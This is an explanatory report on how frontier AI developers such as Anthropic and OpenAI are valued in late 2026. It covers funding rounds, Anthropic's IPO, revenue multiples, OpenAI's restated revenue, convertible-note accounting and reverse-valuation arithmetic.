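# AI developers' valuations, owners and government contracts, and their effect on company behaviour

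## Who are the frontier developers, and what does a valuation measure?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Training these models costs so much that a developer must either sell shares to raise the money or belong to a larger business that already has it. In early December 2026 the main American developers were:

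- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has traded on the Nasdaq stock exchange since 19 November 2026, and its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before listing.
- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still a private company with a nonprofit foundation among its owners, and it has put off its listing to the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, summarised.
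- Google, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, a listed company.
- SpaceX, a rocket company that went public in June 2026, owns xAI, which makes the Grok models; Elon Musk held about half of SpaceX shortly before the listing, by the account of The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, is a listed company under the voting control of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg.

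Alphabet, SpaceX and Meta also have large businesses outside AI, from search advertising to rocket launches. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put SpaceX's value at close to $1.95 trillion, which covered its rockets, its satellites and xAI. Investors cannot buy shares in xAI alone or in Google's AI laboratory. Only Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations are mostly prices for AI models, so they are easier to compare with each other than with the rest.

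### How a funding round sets a valuation

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. A private company usually gets its share price from a funding round, in which it sells new shares to a few investors at a price they negotiate.

An invented company, Larch, has 900 million shares, held by its founders, staff and early backers. To pay for computing power, Larch sells an investor 100 million new shares at $10 each and receives $1 billion. It now has 1 billion shares, which at $10 each come to $10 billion, and newspapers will report that Larch is worth $10 billion. The investor paid only a tenth of that amount. The rest comes from applying the same $10 price to the 900 million shares that Larch already had.

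The founders and early backers still have their 900 million shares, but their stake has fallen from 100% to 90% of the company, which is called dilution. It need not make them poorer, since Larch has an extra $1 billion in the bank. More dilution usually follows, because staff hold options to buy shares and some lenders hold notes that convert into shares. If Larch's options and notes would create another 200 million shares, its fully diluted count is 1.2 billion, and its fully diluted valuation is $12 billion at the same $10 price.

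In real funding rounds, companies often sell a smaller share than Larch did. Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion (Anthropic 2025), so the new investors bought about 7% of the company, and the price they paid was also used to value the other 93%.

A valuation can also include or exclude the new money. Larch was worth $9 billion "pre-money" (900 million shares at $10) and $10 billion "post-money". The choice affects comparisons between companies. In June 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer compared Anthropic's $900 billion with OpenAI's $730 billion, both pre-money, which put Anthropic 23% ahead. WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* used post-money figures for the same two rounds, $965 billion and $852 billion, which put Anthropic 13% ahead. The post-money lead was smaller because OpenAI had raised more cash in its round.

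The price in a funding round is what a small group of buyers agreed to pay on one date. Those buyers often receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before other shareholders if the company is later sold at a low price, so the price they pay can overstate what an ordinary share would fetch. If demand is weak, outsiders may not find out for months, though they did find out about OpenAI's latest round. According to the Financial Times report that Faisal summarised, OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the first $11 billion in early November. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the round at the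 start of December. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest. Investors have so far put up less than 1% of the $1.25 trillion, and the next buyer may well not pay the price they agreed to.

### What changes once shares trade publicly

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public, and they then trade on an exchange. Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). It offered about 956 million new shares, and existing holders sold another 24 million and kept the proceeds. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, and seven suppliers and business partners, including Google and Nvidia, bought 313 million non-voting shares at the same price. Anthropic (2026) reported total proceeds of about $119.5 billion before fees, including the money that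 went to existing holders.

At $83 a share, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation was roughly $1.5 trillion, according to a CNBC figure repeated in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That implies about 18 billion shares. So even the largest IPO on record sold only about 8% of the company, and the price of those shares was used to value the rest, as in Larch's round.

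ABC News reported that Anthropic opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading, for a valuation of $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or roughly $1.75 trillion. The following week the shares touched $73.85, and on 30 November they closed at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December they reached $124.17 before dropping back to about $114 the same morning, as the Chinese outlet TMTPost reported in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. With 18 billion shares, the valuation rose from about $1.3 trillion at the low to $2.2 trillion at the high in less than two weeks. Anthropic's business can hardly have grown by two-thirds in that time. A private company's valuation looks steadier mainly because its shares aren't publicly traded.

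This trading was between investors, so it put no money into Anthropic (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A high share price still helps a company indirectly, since the company can pay staff in shares and sell more shares later at the higher price.

After a company lists, some investors buy its shares without assessing the company. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, on 21 December, and funds that copy the index will then have to buy its shares whatever the price.

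A listed company must also publish regular accounts and have an outside auditor check the annual ones, while a private company can mostly choose which figures to release. Before Anthropic's prospectus became public, the data firm PitchBook (2026) listed five gaps between what outsiders knew and what they would need to know to justify a $965 billion valuation. The first was gross margin, the part of sales left after the direct cost of serving customers.

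Even for a listed company, market value depends on which shares are counted, so valuations are comparable only if they count shares the same way. On Anthropic's first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion at $96 a share, which implies about 13 billion shares. The fully diluted count would have given about $1.73 trillion. The same page listed 7.58 billion shares outstanding, which would be worth $728 billion at that price. Anthropic has several classes of share, and the page did not specify which ones were included in the market value or in the number of shares outstanding.

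### Revenue, multiples, profit and cash

Revenue is what a company earns from its customers over a period, before costs. Annualised revenue, or "run-rate" revenue, is recent sales scaled up to a year. The State of AI defines it as the latest month multiplied by twelve, but each company picks its own method, and some multiply a quarter by four. PitchBook uses "ARR", short for annual recurring revenue, a term from the subscription software business. The term fits AI companies loosely, because many of their customers pay by usage and can cut back the next month. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* noted that some businesses were already looking for cheaper models by June 2026.

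A price-to-sales multiple is a valuation divided by a year's revenue. Suppose Larch's monthly sales rose from about $20 million in January to $100 million in December, and came to $600 million for the whole year. Multiplying December by twelve gives annualised revenue of $1.2 billion. With two revenue measures and two share counts, Larch has four multiples:

| Revenue measure | Existing shares ($10 billion) | Fully diluted ($12 billion) |
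|---|---|---|
| Last twelve months: $600 million | 16.7 | 20 |
| December × 12: $1.2 billion | 8.3 | 10 |

Larch looks more than twice as expensive in one corner of the table as in the opposite one, although its share price is $10 in every cell. Larch earned the $600 million, but that figure understates the present size of a company that grew fivefold during the year. The $1.2 billion is up to date, but Larch has not earned it yet and won't if customers leave. The faster a company grows, the wider the gap between the two figures, so an AI developer's apparent price can depend more on the measure used than on which company it is.

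Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, such as salaries and computing. Net profit also accounts for interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owns and owes. Cash flow from operations is the money received from running the business minus the money spent on running it, excluding purchases of long-lived equipment such as data centres.

These measures can differ widely. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million, a net loss of $80.7 billion and a positive operating cash flow of $3.9 billion. Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's shares did, and the company had to record the increase as a loss although it paid out no money. In *Anthropic Files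 Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the notes had in effect already converted, and concludes from the cash flow that Anthropic is profitable. His conclusion holds for cash and for an "adjusted" profit of $1.6 billion, which leaves out pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity, but not for operating profit under standard accounting rules. Pay in shares is also a real cost to the other shareholders, because it dilutes them.

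### Public benefit corporations, usage policies and contract ceilings

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one under Delaware law, and OpenAI's for-profit company took the same form in 2025. In its S-1, Anthropic describes a duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The statute does not set how much weight each gets. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so members of the public who are harmed cannot. In practice, the form protects directors who give up some profit for the stated purpose more than it requires them to do so. Axios suggested that some investors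 might pay less for the stock because of this form.

A usage policy is a developer's rules on what customers may do with its models. It might forbid fraud, help with building weapons, or mass surveillance, and it can forbid uses that the law allows. The customer accepts the policy as part of the contract, and the developer enforces it by refusing requests, watching for misuse and closing accounts. Enforcement often comes after the sale. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its policies. A strict policy can therefore cost a developer money, and a large customer has a reason to bargain over the terms. Governments have sometimes asked for an any-lawful-use term, a clause that lets them use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's policy forbids it.

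A contract ceiling is the most that a government may spend under a contract, and actual spending can be far lower. Suppose an agency signs a five-year contract with Larch that has a $500 million ceiling but commits the agency to buying only a small minimum. In the first year, the agency orders $40 million of work and pays for $25 million of it. The sum to compare with Larch's yearly revenue is closer to $25 million, though news stories will probably report a $500 million contract. The ceiling does show how much the agency could buy without signing a new contract, which may matter to a company hoping for more orders.

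### What is in dispute

Investors and analysts disagree about whether these companies' valuations follow their sales. In mid-2026, PitchBook divided each company's valuation by a score it had devised for the quality of a business. The result was $117.7 billion per point for Anthropic and $177.5 billion for OpenAI, and PitchBook concluded that the market had mispriced one of them. That may be right, but investors may have been paying for something the score leaves out, such as an expectation of much larger sales later.

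The other dispute is over whether owners and government customers change what a developer releases, to whom, and under what restrictions. That would be unsurprising, since shareholders with enough votes can replace directors and a government can take its business elsewhere. But employees also have influence. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that staff who joined for its safety mission might leave if they came to feel it was not living up to its values. The five developers also differ in their founders, products, main customers and owners, so a difference in behaviour between two of them could have any of several causes. Better evidence would be a developer that changed course soon after its owners or customers changed, while a similar company without such a change carried on as before.

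## How closely do valuations follow sales?

The most reliable sales figures for a developer that mainly sells AI models are those Anthropic filed before its listing, because investors can sue a company that misstates its sales in a prospectus. Anthropic's 2026 figures are unaudited, however. Most of OpenAI's figures come from press reports of what it told investors, and in October 2026 one widely reported figure fell by $20 billion.

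### What Anthropic has sold

The figures in Anthropic's October prospectus ran to the end of June. The company added the third quarter in an amended filing on 2 November. Rijo (2026) summarised that filing in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Subtracting the second-quarter figures from those for the first half gives the first-quarter figures.

| 2026 | Revenue | Revenue × 4 | Operating result |
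|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Before the filing, the Financial Times had reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, within 1% of the filed number. Revenue in the same quarter a year earlier was $1.4 billion, so sales grew about twelvefold. Most of the growth came from existing customers spending more. Anthropic put its "net revenue retention" at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

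Anthropic's revenue growth slowed over the summer, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The increase was also smaller in dollars, at $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Mowshowitz blames a run of unpopular Claude models and a strong OpenAI model, and also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

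Anthropic's sales growth then seems to have sped up again, as its annualised revenue rose more in October than in August and September combined. It had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to The News International's *OpenAI's revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026). The filed figures in Nolan's *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (2026) put it at about $71 billion in late September and about $81 billion at the end of October.

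Anthropic attributed the third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Renting at short notice costs the company much more than booking capacity years ahead. The company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charges and pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15%.

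### The multiple at the listing price

Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.49 trillion fully diluted, according to a Financial Times figure repeated in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). That is 22 times annual sales, estimated as four times third-quarter revenue, or 18 times the $81 billion that Anthropic gave for the end of October.

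Anthropic's valuation is about 40 times its sales over the twelve months to September 2026. The company sold $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its sales in the last quarter of 2025 were probably between the $1.4 billion of the third quarter and the $4.7 billion of the first quarter of 2026, which gives a multiple between 39 and 43.

Anthropic's valuation also included its cash. Dina (2026), *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn*, reports that the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June. The listing and the sale of shares to business partners raised another $117.6 billion before fees, based on the sums Anthropic announced at the close. Together these come to roughly $250 billion, a sixth of the valuation. Excluding that cash, investors valued the business itself at about $1.24 trillion, or 18 times annualised third-quarter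 revenue.

### Anthropic's multiple fell as its sales grew

Anthropic sold shares at five different prices between March 2025 and its listing. The revenue figures below are the run-rates nearest to each date, and the figure for the end of 2024 comes from the investment firm InterCapital.

| Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | about $1 billion (end of 2024) | about 61 |
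| September 2025 | $183 billion | just over $5 billion (August) | about 36 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | $1.49 trillion | $81 billion (end of October) | 18 |

The March 2025 multiple is too high because it uses a revenue figure that was two months old, and Anthropic's sales had grown since then. The true multiple was probably nearer 45. Even so, the multiple fell from each valuation to the next, because sales grew by a larger percentage than the valuation. Between May and November 2026, for instance, annualised revenue rose 72% and the valuation rose 54%.

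The multiple fell from 51 in May to 22 in November if both figures use sales in the last completed quarter times four. Comparing November's 22 with May's run-rate multiple of 21 mixes two measures of sales and makes the multiple seem to have risen slightly.

One would expect the multiple to fall if investors had paid early for growth that then arrived. In March 2025 they were paying almost entirely for sales that Anthropic had not yet made. By November 2026 it had made many of those sales, and with $81 billion of annualised revenue it can't easily grow another eightyfold.

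The valuation rose with sales, though far less than proportionally. This series is weak evidence that sales determine the valuation, because both numbers rose throughout, and any two things that keep rising will appear to move together. A more informative test would be what happened to a developer's valuation when its sales stopped growing, as OpenAI's did in the autumn of 2026.

### OpenAI's prices and its restated sales

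OpenAI's multiple moved differently, rising during 2025. The company raised money at a $300 billion valuation in March, and in June it reported annualised revenue of $10 billion, which gives a multiple of about 30. In October employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, or about 38 times the $13 billion the press had reported in August.

OpenAI was next valued at $852 billion, in March 2026. *Anthropic's S-1*, by the share broker Augment, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter. That is $22.8 billion a year, which gives a multiple of 37. OpenAI's multiple therefore held up while its sales roughly doubled, whereas Anthropic's multiple fell quickly over the same period.

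In late September 2026, The News International reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion and had risen more than 70% since the start of July. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion. A source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion, in a story KSL carried as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

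OpenAI can hardly have lost 30% of its sales in nine days, so the two figures must have measured different things. The annualised $70 billion is hard to reconcile with press reports that put OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion. It would mean sales of $5.8 billion in September, leaving only $2.1 billion a month for July and August. OpenAI was already selling $1.9 billion a month at the start of the year, so its sales would have had to stay almost flat until August and then nearly triple in a month.

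The monthly figures are much more consistent with $50 billion. If annualised sales grew by 70% to reach that level, they started at about $29 billion, and revenue over the three months would total roughly $10 billion. The reported growth rate may therefore have been right and the level wrong, which would happen if the reported measure ran about 40% above revenue all quarter. One possible reason is that it annualised bookings, which are contracts customers have signed, instead of revenue, as Augment notes some companies do. Another is that it included money that OpenAI's partners keep. These figures don't show which explanation is correct.

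The restatement matters because OpenAI was trying to sell shares at the time. It had asked for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and its first buyers later agreed to $1.25 trillion.

| Annualised revenue | Multiple at $1.4 trillion (sought) | Multiple at $1.25 trillion (agreed) |
|---|---|---|
| $70 billion, as first reported | 20 | 18 |
| $50 billion, as restated | 28 | 25 |
| $40 billion, third quarter × 4 | 35 | 31 |

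By the first figure, OpenAI was slightly cheaper relative to sales than Anthropic had been in May. The same $1.4 trillion valuation was 35 times sales if annual sales are estimated as four times third-quarter revenue.

The $1.4 trillion figure is an asking price at which nobody is known to have bought, so it does not belong in a series of valuations. The $1.25 trillion figure is more reliable because investors have committed $11 billion at that valuation, though OpenAI has not yet filled the round.

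Even at the agreed price, OpenAI was more expensive relative to sales than Anthropic was at its listing. OpenAI's multiple was 25 on the latest run-rate, against Anthropic's 18, and 31 on third-quarter revenue, against 22. At Anthropic's multiples, OpenAI would have been worth about $900 billion, not much more than in March. Only Anthropic was still growing. If current sales and recent growth determined the price, OpenAI should have had the lower multiple.

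### Sales through cloud partners

Some of the gap could come from how each company counts sales made through a partner. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model from Larch, an invented company, and the cloud company keeps $20. Larch can record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, which accountants call gross reporting, or $80 of revenue, which is net reporting. Its cash and profit are the same either way. Under US accounting rules, the choice depends mainly on whether Larch or the cloud company controls the service before the customer receives it.

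This matters a good deal for Anthropic because nearly half of its revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan's report on the prospectus. OpenAI complained in a staff memo that Anthropic counts such sales gross, while OpenAI counts them net.

The effect is probably too small to explain the difference in multiples. If the cloud companies kept 20% of what customers paid (an invented figure), net reporting would lower Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue from $67.8 billion to about $61 billion and raise its multiple from 22 to 24. The cloud companies would have to keep nearly 60% for Anthropic's multiple to reach OpenAI's 31.

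### How a higher valuation produced an $80.7 billion loss

Profit is even less useful than sales for explaining these valuations, because Anthropic's valuation itself drove the largest item in its accounts, the charge on its convertible notes.

Suppose Larch borrows $100 million and lets the lender take 10 million shares instead of repayment. At $10 a share, the shares are worth as much as the loan. Larch then raises money at $30 a share. The lender can now claim shares worth $300 million, so Larch increases the debt in its accounts to $300 million and records a $200 million loss, even though it has paid nothing. If the share price had fallen, Larch could have recorded a gain.

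Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and it recorded a loss of $72.4 billion on its notes for the first half of the year. Agreements to sell further notes to Google and Amazon added $8.8 billion to the loss, according to Dina. The two losses total $81.2 billion, slightly more than the net loss of $80.7 billion. The operating loss was only $0.7 billion, so other items, which would include interest on Anthropic's cash, must have contributed a gain of about $1.1 billion.

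Over the same six months, Anthropic took in more cash than it spent. Its operations generated $3.93 billion, and it spent $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, leaving about $3.45 billion of free cash flow (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Anthropic has so far rented most of its computing power, and it has promised to spend far more on it in future.

The pattern continued in the third quarter. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment for financing agreements.

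When the lenders convert their notes into shares, they dilute the other shareholders. But a fully diluted valuation already counts those new shares, so an investor who uses it and also marks Anthropic down for the $72.4 billion counts the notes twice.

OpenAI's accounts have a similar gap. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the adviser's newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI lost $20.9 billion on operations and $60.4 billion overall in a year when it took in $13.07 billion. It attributes the difference between the two losses to the same kind of revaluation. Revaluation doesn't explain the operating loss, which was much larger than Anthropic's and came from spending $34 billion that year.

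### Why SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta have no AI multiple

A valuation multiple compares a business's price with its own sales. The share prices of SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta reflect much more than AI, so they can't be used on their own to calculate a multiple for each company's AI business.

An analyst can estimate what the other businesses are worth and subtract, but the result depends heavily on the estimate. SpaceX was worth about $1.95 trillion in November. If its rockets and satellites account for $1.5 trillion of that, xAI is worth $450 billion. Raising the estimate by 13%, to $1.7 trillion, reduces xAI's value by almost half, to $250 billion.

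xAI last had a price of its own in February 2026, when SpaceX bought it in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer tested that price. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, one of several suppliers that Tully lists, and it can profit from AI even when customers choose Claude over Grok.

Alphabet sells access to Gemini, but it also uses the models in its search engine, where the benefit appears as advertising revenue. It owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. When Anthropic's shares rise, Alphabet becomes more valuable even if its own sales don't change. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and better models may increase that revenue by choosing posts and ads more accurately, but customers don't pay for the models separately.

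### What happened when OpenAI's sales flattened

OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's sales were growing that autumn, and both companies were selling shares, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether sales drive their valuations.

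By price alone, OpenAI did no worse than Anthropic. It came down from the $1.4 trillion it had sought to $1.25 trillion, a cut of 11%. Anthropic listed at $1.49 trillion, 17% to 26% below the anticipated range of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion that Tully gave on 27 October. Expectations are a loose benchmark, however. A day earlier, The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) had put them at $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, down from $2 trillion in August. Against that range, the shortfall was 1% to 15%.

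Slower sales growth probably explains little of Anthropic's shortfall. The Financial Times had already reported the third-quarter figure when Tully wrote, so investors knew about the slowdown while they still expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion or more. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the news had lowered Anthropic's valuation by only about 4%. The October figure, which came out afterwards, was good.

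A falling stock market is the more likely cause. The Nasdaq-100 fell 13% between early October and the listing, according to the Financial Times figure in Dina's report, and investors were worried about tighter regulation and the cost of data centres. If Anthropic had also fallen 13% from Tully's range, it would have been worth $1.57 trillion to $1.74 trillion. It listed below that, but companies often price an IPO a little low to make sure the shares sell, and Anthropic closed its first day at about $1.75 trillion.

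OpenAI's sales may have contributed to that fall. On 8 October, AI stocks dropped on a report that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had believed, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). If so, one developer's sales affected the share prices of others whose own sales had not changed.

The two companies differed much more in how easily they could sell shares. OpenAI cut its fundraising target by at least a third and still had to extend the round in December. A few days before Anthropic set its IPO price, investors had ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, and the company priced them above its range of $70 to $78. Investors often order more shares than they want in a popular IPO, so true demand was smaller, but it clearly exceeded supply.

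This fits the idea that flat sales put buyers off. A private company can keep its price up for a while by selling fewer shares, so weak demand may first appear as an unfilled round. But the two offers also differed in how easily investors could resell their shares. Buyers of Anthropic's listed shares can usually sell them on any trading day, while buyers of OpenAI's must wait for a listing that the company has postponed to 2027. Some investors may have disliked the wait more than the sales figures. The price of the rest of OpenAI's round will be better evidence, especially if its sales stay flat while the stock market recovers.

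Anthropic's share price has moved a long way without any change in its reported sales. On the $81 billion run-rate from the end of October, its multiple was about 16 at the low of $73.85 that AiSeek recorded in late November. It was about 28 at the high of $124.17 that the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported on 4 December. When the shares fell back to $114 that morning, the multiple was 25, the same as OpenAI's at the price its first buyers had agreed. The gap between the two companies' multiples at Anthropic's listing had closed in just over two weeks.

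## What are investors paying for beyond present sales?

When Anthropic listed, buyers valued it at 22 times its annualised third-quarter sales, although it made an operating loss that quarter. Investors and analysts disagree about what future gains those buyers were paying for. Some expect sales to keep growing fast. Others are betting that far more capable AI could bring enormous profits. Sceptics suspect a bubble, in which people buy at a high price mainly because they expect someone else to pay more later.

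### A forecast of fast-growing sales

Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (August 2026) reported that Wall Street was pricing Anthropic on the revenue it might earn in 2028, which the company projected at $190 billion to $200 billion. The listing valuation of $1.49 trillion is less than eight times that projected revenue. Bankers also looked at the valuations of other fast-growing companies. In the version of the story that Euronext carried, the data-analysis company Palantir traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and the internet company Cloudflare at 41.6 times. Anthropic listed at about 27 times its 2026 revenue, which will probably be about $55 billion.

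Earlier in the year, the venture investor Tunguz wrote in *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months* that Anthropic was valued at 17 times its next twelve months' revenue and Palantir at 49 times, although Anthropic was growing nearly three times as fast. He thought the discount partly reflected Anthropic's need for capital and doubts about its profits. Such comparisons can show that Anthropic is cheaper than Palantir relative to revenue, but not that either company is worth its price.

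In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, the New York University finance professor Damodaran (2026) distinguishes pricing from valuing. Pricing means setting a price by comparison, while valuing means estimating the cash a company will produce and working out what that cash is worth today. Two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, he valued the company at $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the valuation at which it listed three weeks later. The Chinese finance site 金融界, in *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), reported that his main assumptions were revenue close to $1 trillion by 2036 and an operating margin of about 27%. His estimates of 2036 revenue ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best.

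That growth will be worth much only if competitors don't take the profit. In *Chasing New Frontiers*, Khan (2026), an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, expects Anthropic to earn unusually high returns for ten years despite competition, because businesses will pay extra for the most capable model and Anthropic has secured computing power years in advance.

The investment firm Coatue greatly underestimated Anthropic's growth. In January 2026 it expected Anthropic to earn $18 billion of revenue that year and to end the year at an annualised $30 billion, according to slides described in *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030* (Newcomer, 2026). Anthropic sold $33.2 billion in nine months and reached $81 billion annualised by the end of October. But by early December its valuation had also passed Coatue's projection for 2030. Someone who buys at that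 price needs growth well beyond what Coatue had forecast.

### What a $1.5 trillion valuation requires

A reverse valuation starts from the price and works out what the company must achieve to justify it. The assumptions here are illustrative.

1. Buyers want a return of 12% a year for ten years, so $1.5 trillion must grow to about $4.7 trillion.
2. Investors at that point pay 25 times annual profit, so Anthropic must earn about $186 billion a year.
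3. Anthropic keeps 30% of its revenue as profit after tax, so it needs revenue of about $620 billion a year.
4. It starts from annualised third-quarter sales of $67.8 billion, so revenue must grow by about 25% a year.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Revenue needed in ten years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $620 billion | 25% |
| Profit margin of 15%, not 30% | $1.24 trillion | 34% |
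| Investors pay 15 times profit, not 25 | $1.04 trillion | 31% |
| Number of shares grows 2% a year | $760 billion | 27% |
| Starting price of $114 a share (4 December) | $850 billion | 29% |

Growth of 25% a year for a decade is rare in a company this size but has happened. Amazon grew about 27% a year between 2010 and 2020, from a base half as large. But Amazon kept only about 5.5% of its 2020 revenue as profit, and a 30% margin would also be harder for Anthropic to achieve than 25% growth. Even Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was only 15% in the third quarter.

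Damodaran assumed a lower margin and more revenue. His operating margin of 27% leaves about 21% after US federal tax. At that margin, this calculation requires revenue of about $870 billion, fairly close to his forecast. His worst case, revenue of $200 billion, would make Anthropic worth only about $340 billion today at the same margin. So his published revenue range alone includes outcomes that would make Anthropic a good investment and others that would lose investors more than three-quarters of their money.

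In June, PitchBook analyst Rolfes (2026) asked in *Anthropic* what would justify the company's valuation, then $965 billion. He also used a 12% return but assumed cash flow would grow only 3% a year after 2030, so nearly all the growth had to come before then. For that valuation, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, or growth of 62% to 73% a year. His central case fell short of that and gave a value of $550 billion to $875 billion. A value of $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion required a gross margin of at least 55%.

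Anthropic listed at a valuation in that upper range, but its margin was too low to support it, by Rolfes's estimate. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes put the margin needed for a valuation of about $2 trillion at 70%. The shares were trading at about that valuation in early December. Anthropic kept 52% of revenue after computing costs in the second quarter and 42% in the third, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Its sales, however, had grown faster than Rolfes expected.

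A reverse valuation can also make a price look easy to justify. *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026) calculated that a $1.4 trillion valuation needs only $280 billion of revenue, assuming a 20% profit margin and a valuation of 25 times profit. That revenue would support the price once Anthropic earns it. If that took ten years, the shares would be worth no more in 2036 than in 2026, and buyers would have earned no return.

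### A bet on far more capable AI

Some investors think a forecast based on today's products misses most of the value. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026), Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market exceeded $30 trillion. This is the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, and it is roughly the size of the US economy. Trefis' *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026) explains the idea behind such figures. Businesses spend about $1 trillion a year on software, but they spend far more on lawyers, analysts and other professionals whose work AI might do.

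Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to get there by "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Rijo reported that Anthropic added a warning to its first amended filing that it might "imminently" reach the point at which AI dramatically accelerates progress, a threshold defined in its own safety framework. In its next amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

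A small chance of success can support a large part of the price. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic has a 10% chance of winning a tenth of that $30 trillion market within ten years. It would then have $3 trillion of revenue and, with the 30% margin and 25 times profit used above, would be worth $22.5 trillion. Discounted at 12% a year, that is worth $7.2 trillion today, and a 10% chance of it is worth about $720 billion. Anthropic then needs to be worth only about $860 billion in the other 90% of cases to justify $1.5 trillion, which is within Rolfes's central range.

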